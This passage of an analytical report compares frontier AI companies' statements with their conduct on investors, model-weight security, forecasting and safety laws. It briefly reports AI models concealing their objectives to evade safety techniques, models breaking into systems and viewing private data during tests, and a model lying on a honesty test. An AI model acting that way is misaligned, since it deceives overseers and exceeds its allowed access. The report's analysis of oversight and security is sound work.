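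A future agreement could require an independent inspector, similar to the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies. An inspector with access to the military's logs could check whether the military follows the limits in its contract with Anthropic.

### Chinese customers and Gulf investors

Anthropic had long refused to offer Claude inside China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, wherever that company is based. It said such firms could be forced to share data with their governments, and could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models.

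An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic had just reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion, so losing $200 million to $300 million a year would have cut it by about 4% to 6%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. The ban protected Anthropic from some copying and matched Amodei's support for export controls on chips. If he also hoped it would win goodwill in Washington, it won little, since Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company five months later.

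Amodei made a very different decision about investors. In 2024 Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for a block of its shares, citing national security. In July 2025, *Wired* published a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money it would be much harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

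Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over power. Investors would get a financial stake but no say in the company. He still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, because they would give authoritarian governments control over the hardware. He recognised that Anthropic's hope of further investment could give the investors influence anyway, and said the company should refuse if they asked for more than a financial stake. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025, the same week as the ban on Chinese-owned customers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, helped lead the next round in February 2026.

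Both decisions follow from a belief that the danger lies in autocracies obtaining powerful models and chips, but not from a broader belief that Anthropic should avoid strengthening autocracies, since profits strengthen them too. The sums also matter, because Anthropic gave up a few hundred million dollars in sales and accepted money from a pool that Amodei thought was hundreds of times larger. His memo was partly meant to persuade employees, who might have objected. It is still unusually good evidence for the competition view, because it shows a chief executive telling his own staff that he was setting aside a scruple to keep up with competitors.

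### OpenAI's "democratic AI" in Abu Dhabi

Altman has appealed to democracy at least as freely. In July 2024 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and adopt its products, and presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI".

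The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI and several American companies agreed to work with G42, an Emirati technology group, on a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. They planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the chairman of MGX, an investor in OpenAI. Amodei ruled out this kind of project for Anthropic in his memo.

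OpenAI worked with the US government on the agreement. The company argues that countries will build on Chinese technology if American companies refuse to supply them, and that American systems reflect better values. Emirati users may be freer with ChatGPT than with a Chinese chatbot that censors political questions, but the same argument would justify selling to almost any autocracy that might otherwise buy from China. In practice, outsiders could tell from OpenAI's use of "democratic" that it wants American technology to win, but could tell very little about which governments it will work with.

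The terms could still show that "democratic" means something more. OpenAI published the clause that forbids the Pentagon to use its models to track Americans. Publishing a clause that forbade the Emirati government to track its own residents would be stronger evidence of a commitment to democratic AI than another essay on the subject, because those residents cannot vote their rulers out.

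## Whether security practice matches the dangers companies describe

Even if a company refuses to sell its models to a hostile government, that government's hackers can steal the model weights. Among the leaders of frontier developers, Amodei has the most reason to worry about this. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had feared for many years that an authoritarian state would build AI stronger than America's. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China for that reason, and in November he again urged the United States to maintain export controls while it works with China on safety.

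Export controls make it harder to train a powerful model, but someone who steals the weights can skip the training. RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

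So anyone who supports export controls on these grounds should also want to protect their own company's model weights from the same governments. The controls would still do some good even if every American company's weights leaked, because a government short of chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model and would struggle to train its successor. But the controls cost chipmakers sales, and an AI company that lobbies for them while leaving its weights exposed could undo much of the benefit.

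### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior or security staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers by their resources and defined a security level for each group.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
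| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular of a report its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights. A defender has to deal with every one that an attacker is able to use.

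For level 4, a company would keep its weights on isolated machines, encrypt them even while in use, and install hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while its answers are short text. At 100 kilobytes a second, enough for thousands of words, copying one terabyte would take nearly four months, which gives the defenders time to notice.

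Level 5 would add completely isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights. RAND thought no company could reach this level yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Isolation is also difficult for a business that has to keep its models online for customers.

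### What companies disclose

Wang and colleagues found that companies did worse on protecting unreleased model weights than on any other commitment they had made to the White House. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers looked for public evidence of cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

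These scores may understate companies' real security, since describing a defence in detail can help an attacker get past it. The zeros for Palantir, Salesforce and Meta also mean little, because the first two are not mainly model developers and Meta was publishing the weights of its flagship model at the time. But on each of the three points, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves. The scores are poor evidence that companies' weights were unprotected, but they show that in 2024 outsiders had almost no way to find out whether they were.

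### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers, which makes it easier to criticise. In October 2024 it described the controls it planned for ASL-3, the safety level it would activate the following May. Employees would no longer have standing access to the model weights, and would need a colleague's approval for temporary access. Anthropic would also search its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimates that ASL-3 security would occupy 5% to 10% of the company's employees. That would be roughly 280 to 560 people, based on LinkedIn's July 2026 count of its workforce.

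Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees, but not by a government that specifically targeted the company. It excluded those government attacks because it expected its tests to confirm that the models would not make a state much more dangerous.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the part of its ASL-3 security standard that covers employees. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded any insider working for a foreign state, and anyone who had access, or could request temporary access, to the systems that process weights. It still covered only the insiders who would find theft hardest. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 now fell short of it in that respect. Eight days later Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4, the first model it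 released under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to make this possible, and said few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that automate research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself. This is a reasonable account of which risk is larger, but a single thief could give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the stolen weights. RAND mentions two leaks of leading models, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Mistral said an employee of an early customer leaked its model.

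Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, which looks bad. The company may not have been on track to be ready, or preparing for the launch may have forced its staff to work out exactly what the standard covered. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, but published nothing that would let outsiders tell which of these happened.

The larger retreat came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The old policy required Anthropic to have protection against theft by states before it trained or released a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Williams and Freund equate that protection with RAND's level 4. Version 3.0 made level 4 a recommendation for the whole industry and kept ASL-3 as Anthropic's own commitment. Karnofsky points out that level 5 isn't yet possible, which is a good reason not to promise it but doesn't explain why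 Anthropic dropped its commitment to level 4.

Four months later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". This undercuts the original reason for leaving hostile states out of ASL-3, since a state would gain much from stealing such a tool. Mythos Preview also weakens the 2025 policy's assumption that only about ten non-state groups had the backing and skill to attack through previously unknown flaws, because the model could find such flaws cheaply. By the summer of 2026, the protection Anthropic had promised therefore fell clearly short of the danger Amodei described.

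Anthropic has done more than it promised. By April it had launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects, aimed at unprecedented levels of security. In November it delayed its next pretraining run, and Amodei said the two main reasons were alignment and better protection for the weights. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code. Attackers can get into a company's systems by tampering with outside software before it reaches the company.

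Customers would hardly notice better security for model weights, so the delay is good evidence that Amodei takes theft seriously. It is also an admission that Anthropic's security in November was not good enough for the model it was about to train.

### What the other developers promise

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. But it says Google's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, which is close to the position Anthropic reached in February 2026.

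OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the kinds of controls required for "High" models, such as access management and audits, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level. OpenAI had not yet defined a security standard for "Critical" models, and promised to halt development of any such model until it had. It slowed work on Astra, which reached the "Critical" level, and Deutscher reports that it has since delayed its next flagship model too.

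Meta promised in 2025 to restrict a critically dangerous model to a few experts and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. The commercial condition gives Meta a lot of discretion. But Zuckerberg mainly fears concentrated power, and Meta already publishes some of its weights, so modest security contradicts his stated philosophy less than it would contradict Amodei's. In its 2025 framework, xAI promised enough security to stop a motivated non-state thief but made no equivalent promise about states. Given how much Musk says he fears AI, one might expect xAI to promise stronger security.

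Neither these documents nor Anthropic's current policy contains a firm, unconditional promise to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Although Amodei has repeatedly warned about hostile states, Anthropic has not made such a promise and kept it.

### Two incidents in October 2026

In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

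If Anthropic's account is right, the intrusion is weak evidence about how well the model weights are protected, because a careful company stores them separately from payroll data. Salary records and private messages could still help a spy decide which employee to approach. The intrusion's speed is more worrying, because RAND defined its security levels on the assumption that a serious attack takes skilled people a long time. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A defence that met level 3 in 2024 may therefore stop fewer attackers now.

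On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI told reporters it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. A microphone can't copy the terabytes of data that make up the weights, so the case provides almost no evidence about how well OpenAI protects them.

It could capture research secrets, though. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can reveal a valuable training method. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot lock it in one place as it can with weights. A government that learned how to train better models would also get more out of the chips it already had. Leaders who support export controls should worry almost as much about protecting these secrets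 as about protecting the weights, but most of their published commitments concern the weights.

### Weak belief or a hard problem

Companies might protect their weights less well than their warnings call for either because their leaders don't really believe the warnings or because nobody knows how to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. There is good evidence that the problem is hard. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, has since proposed a national effort to reach level 5. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants defence and intelligence agencies to help agree on guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype in a government facility. Neither proposal would make much sense if companies could buy the necessary protection.

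Difficulty explains the absence of level 5 security better than it explains the other gaps. In May 2025, Anthropic said its models did not need protection against trusted insiders, not that such protection was too hard. Companies also started late. An early member of Anthropic's security team recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the team had two part-time members in 2022. Anthropic was small then, but its founders were already worried about AI.

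Competition may also explain some of the gap. Isolated networks and temporary access slow researchers down, so a leader who believes in the danger and has the technology to reduce it could still put off using that technology while rivals work faster.

Companies could release information that would help distinguish between these explanations without making theft easier. They could publish the number of people who can copy the weights and how it has changed. Reducing that number requires no new technology, so a company that had not done so could hardly blame technical difficulty. Companies could also disclose what share of their staff and computing budget goes to security, and which level 4 measures they have yet to adopt. For each missing measure, they could tell an auditor whether the equipment does not exist, costs too much or would slow research.

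The best evidence would come from simulated cyberattacks, which Amodei wants auditors to use to test how well companies protect their weights. An auditor could publish the RAND security level a company withstood and give the details only to the company and the government. If a company had adopted every available level 4 measure and still failed against state-level attackers, that would point to technical difficulty. If it failed because hundreds of employees could still copy the weights, its leaders' warnings about hostile states would deserve much less trust.

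## How forecasters and regulators can use company statements

Few auditors have published results of that kind, so a forecaster predicting what a frontier developer will do next must rely mostly on its past conduct and its statements, and should consider the conduct first. A manifesto is most useful for adjusting an estimate already based on what companies in a similar position usually do.

### Starting from a base rate

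A forecaster can use the rate of past revisions to estimate the chance that Anthropic will revise its safety framework in the next six months, without reading any of Amodei's essays. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) starts with the original policy of September 2023, and the version numbers suggest eight revisions by July 2026, or one every 4.2 months. If revisions came independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any six months would be 1 − e^(−6/4.2), or 76%.

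Whether Anthropic will loosen the policy matters more. At least three of the eight revisions relaxed an important rule. One widened the escape clause, one excluded more insiders from the security standard, and one dropped the pause commitment. The same formula gives a 41% chance of another such change within six months. This estimate is crude, because revisions tend to come in bunches and other readers might count differently, but it is a better starting point than an impression formed by reading an essay.

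Forecasters and regulators can next consider the company's commercial position. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Nineteen months later, Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. Hermle and Leicht had reasoned from the economics of the industry and paid little attention to what its leaders believed. But the same reasoning would not have predicted the training delay Anthropic announced in November, so it isn't enough on its own either.

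The forecaster should assess the statement itself only after that, asking how specific it is, what the company would give up by keeping it, who could enforce it, and what became of similar statements by the same company. For example, forecasters could learn much more from Zuckerberg's promise to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 than from his promise of "some open source models soon".

A promise that requires a large sacrifice reveals more about a company if the company keeps it, but the company is also less likely to keep it. Enforcement matters because it adds a penalty for breaking the promise. A committee of OpenAI's foundation can stop a release, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could have made it honour the pause commitment.

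A company's record is most useful for judging new statements of the same kind. In its published proposal for a federal AI law, Anthropic wrote that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacted a regime at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures. The proposal also listed licensing evaluators as one function such a law might cover, but the draft bill that leaked in October let evaluators certify themselves. When Anthropic next publishes a legislative proposal, a forecaster should expect the text it offers Congress to be somewhat weaker. That record doesn't help predict whether Anthropic will publish its next system card on time.

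Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can also supply a starting estimate. On 6 September, the price on Polymarket implied an 88.5% chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 31 October, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic missed that date and listed on 19 November. About one in nine events priced at 88.5% should fail to happen, so a single miss doesn't discredit the market. A question about a pause is harder to settle than one about a public listing, because someone has to define the pause and someone has to be able to observe it.

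### Will Anthropic start training in January?

Forecasters could practise on Anthropic's current delay to pretraining, which it plans to end in January unless it needs more time. They could ask whether Anthropic will have begun pretraining by 31 January 2027. The answer could come from Anthropic, its embedded evaluators or matching reports by two major news organisations. If none of these has provided an answer by the end of March, the question should be void, because companies rarely announce the start of a training run, so silence would not show that Anthropic was still waiting.

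OpenAI and Anthropic had already ended three training pauses during 2026, at least in part. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold beyond its two-week pause in August. That suggests roughly a one in three chance that a pause will overrun, but the sample is far too small to trust. Anthropic's promise of a delay of "at least" six weeks is another reason to expect some slippage.

Anthropic's finances give mixed evidence about whether it will wait. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), calculated from the company's prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it could afford to wait. But its growth had slowed in the third quarter, and he put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) noted that some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of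 demand. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models, which gives it more reason to have a successor ready.

New shareholders can't vote to end the delay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Amodei and his cofounders therefore have room to act on their beliefs. But no law sets the security standard Anthropic is trying to reach, so no outsider can force it to keep waiting. Together, these considerations lower the chance of an overrun from one in three to perhaps one in five.

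The table breaks the forecast down by view. All the percentages are judgements, and readers can replace them with their own.

| When pretraining begins | If beliefs guide conduct | If beliefs are positioning | If competition overrides beliefs | Forecast, weighting the views equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 January | 60% | 85% | 90% | 78% |
| February to April | 30% | 14% | 9% | 18% |
| After April | 10% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

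If Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, they will extend the delay whenever the security work is late, and such work is often late. If the delay was mainly for show, Anthropic has already had most of the benefit, though its shares rose so much on the announcement that it might be tempted to announce another. If competition drives its decisions, Anthropic can delay for six weeks, since OpenAI lost about as much time in the autumn, but not for much longer while OpenAI trains its next model.

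The forecast depends little on which view is right. Someone who gives the competition view 50% weight, the belief view 30% and the positioning view 20% would put the chance of a January start at 80% instead of 78%.

The result should change a reader's mind only if Anthropic waits past January. If a reader considers the three views equally likely and applies Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of companies that delay, a January start lowers the probability of the belief view from 33% to 26%. A start between February and April raises it to 57%, and a wait beyond April raises it to 83%. A January start is only weak evidence against the belief view because a sincere company would also begin then if its safeguards were ready.

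Anthropic's reason for any further delay matters too. A delay caused by a late chip shipment, for example, would not be evidence about anybody's beliefs. If Anthropic starts in January, its embedded evaluators could provide better evidence than the start date by reporting whether the security and alignment work met the standard. Starting on time over their objections would count heavily against the belief view.

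### Other tests with dates

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The deadline implements the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Even if each company had a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all six would comply is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one would miss the deadline.

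All three views predict that most of the companies will hire an auditor, because doing so is cheap and visible. The terms of the contracts will be better evidence, such as whether the auditor may examine models that only staff use, publish criticism, or stay on after an unfavourable report. If beliefs guide conduct, Anthropic and OpenAI should give their auditors more freedom than Meta and Nvidia do. The companies that profess the most concern should be no more generous than the others on terms that outsiders seldom see if their beliefs are positioning.

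Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, so it should publish at least one by early June 2027. Forecasters can check whether the report justifies going ahead by arguing that Anthropic's rivals are creating similar danger anyway. If the competition view is right, Anthropic will rely on that argument more as its models become more dangerous. It would be evidence against the view if Anthropic instead called the risk unacceptable and stopped while its rivals continued.

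Muse Wonder, which Meta launched with closed weights, offers another test. If Meta follows Zuckerberg's stated philosophy, it will publish the weights while Muse Wonder is still its best model, by, say, 30 June 2027. Meta's commercial position suggests it will instead wait until it has something better to sell. Anyone can easily check whether the weights are available to download.

### What makes a statement binding

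Regulators, unlike forecasters, can attach penalties to company statements that turn out to be false. California's SB 53 does this for safety frameworks, which large developers must publish and follow. According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, they must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Williams and Freund add that companies must send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

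SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An essay can therefore carry some legal risk. For example, the state could sue if a chief executive wrote that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon when the company's own tests had shown that it could. An honest prediction that proved wrong, or a change of mind, would not be grounds for a suit.

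New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Hochul's office said developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours and could pay up to $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the AI Act. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework and report on its models to the European Commission, and can use this to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

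Older laws cover some of the rest. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers. But courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. These laws can therefore reach a company's false claim that it tests every model before release, but probably not its claim to care deeply about safety. So the specific statements that are most useful to forecasters are also the easiest to enforce.

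### Anthropic's two frameworks

On 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it would use to comply with the law. The framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, reported that Anthropic was the first major technology company to release such a plan, and quoted the company's view that under the new law companies' transparency commitments "can’t be abandoned quietly". Anthropic says the law requires developers to be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but gives them flexibility in how they do so.

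Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the RSP because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Calvin objected that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. So the framework, which has legal force, promises less than the more detailed RSP, which has none. A hurried reader could miss this difference because Anthropic describes both documents under one heading on its voluntary commitments web page.

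Two months later Anthropic publicly dropped the pause commitment from the RSP. SB 53 could not have prevented this, because the RSP was not the framework Anthropic had filed to comply with the law. Even if it had been, SB 53 might not have made much difference, since a company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's wording had been accurate, because the law only stops companies from abandoning a commitment quietly.

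According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends both the compliance framework and the new RSP as ways to stay flexible. Amodei has a point, because a company that faces fines for breaking a rule will want to be sure it can follow that rule. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 on the grounds that frontier developers should be open about how they manage these risks, and the public learned much more about how Anthropic manages them from the RSP than from the compliance framework.

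### Alleged breaches

Gallagher draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, to describe several times when a company seems to have broken its own framework.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in hacking ability. Critics said the Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It has no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

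The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on each problem. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance rises materially. A spokesperson first said the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

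xAI's case is the simplest. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI did this, but it was by February 2026, when OpenAI and Google made their releases. Gallagher, writing that spring, reported no enforcement action over any of the three. The OpenAI dispute shows how difficult enforcement could be, because a state lawyer would have to prove what a sentence in OpenAI's framework meant. OpenAI published its narrower compliance document in May, which reduces the room for such disputes but also gives the state less to enforce.

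California still has to work out much of this in practice. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The prospectus and the essays

Anthropic made its share-sale prospectus public on 26 October. US securities law is much stricter about prospectuses than about essays. People who buy newly issued shares can sue the company over a materially false or missing fact without proving that it meant to deceive them. The State of AI described the company's dilemma before the filing. If Anthropic described the danger as its own staff do, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators a signed admission, and its candour would carry a penalty for the first time.

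Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Anthropic also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. According to Mills, the company conceded that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safeguards.

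Mills calls the filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his view, the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Amodei's essays and interviews are blunter than the filing. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

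The length of the warnings proves little. Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, but a company can be sued for leaving out a risk and is rarely sued for including too many. Admissions about events that have already happened deserve more weight. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one had gained administrator access and viewed a person's private information. Anthropic had a strong legal reason to disclose this, because in 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for continuing to describe a data-security failure as a mere possibility after it had discovered one.

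The prospectus was a poor guide to Anthropic's next decision. Mowshowitz concluded from it on 28 October that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally delaying its next model. A company seeking investment has good reason to understate the sacrifices it may make, since investors could hold it to anything more definite. Forecasters should therefore treat the commitments in a prospectus as close to the least the company will do, and use the essays to estimate how much further it might go.

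The two sources also differ on automated research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that using AI to build better AI is central to its business and that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Yet Amodei has asked for legal limits on the speed of that work. The two positions are consistent if the limits bind every company, but until a legislature passes them, the business plan is the safer basis for a forecast.

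### Enforceable promises and smaller ones

The main objection to enforcing companies' promises is that companies will make fewer promises. This is already happening, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a thinner framework for legal purposes alongside their voluntary policies. A legislature could respond by making every published safety policy binding, including Anthropic's RSP. That would end the use of two documents, but companies would probably cut the voluntary one down to match, as they could under any law that enforces only what they volunteer.

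Larger fines for bad test results could also make those results less reliable if companies run the tests themselves. Karnofsky said the old RSP created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in, but that pressure came from a voluntary policy, and a large fine would add to it. An independent tester would remove much of this problem.

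Gallagher argues that auditors alone are not enough. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, since the framework requires so little. She compares AI with accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts, overseen by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the audit standards instead of the companies being audited. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them.

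Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, thinks it is a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little. He argues that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to know the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should lead. That is a good argument against writing technical tests into a statute, but a weaker one against specifying what every framework must cover, such as who can stop a release and which models an outsider must examine. Europe's code already does some of this. METR used it as the main source for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample document with blanks for a developer to fill in, so it is at least practical to write a common minimum.

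A minimum that applies to every developer would also answer Anthropic's complaint that it could not meet the strictest standards alone. Companies could still promise more, and the rule that SB 53 already applies to compliance frameworks would be a reasonable compromise for those extra promises. A company could withdraw a promise whenever it liked, but would have to publish and explain the change within 30 days.
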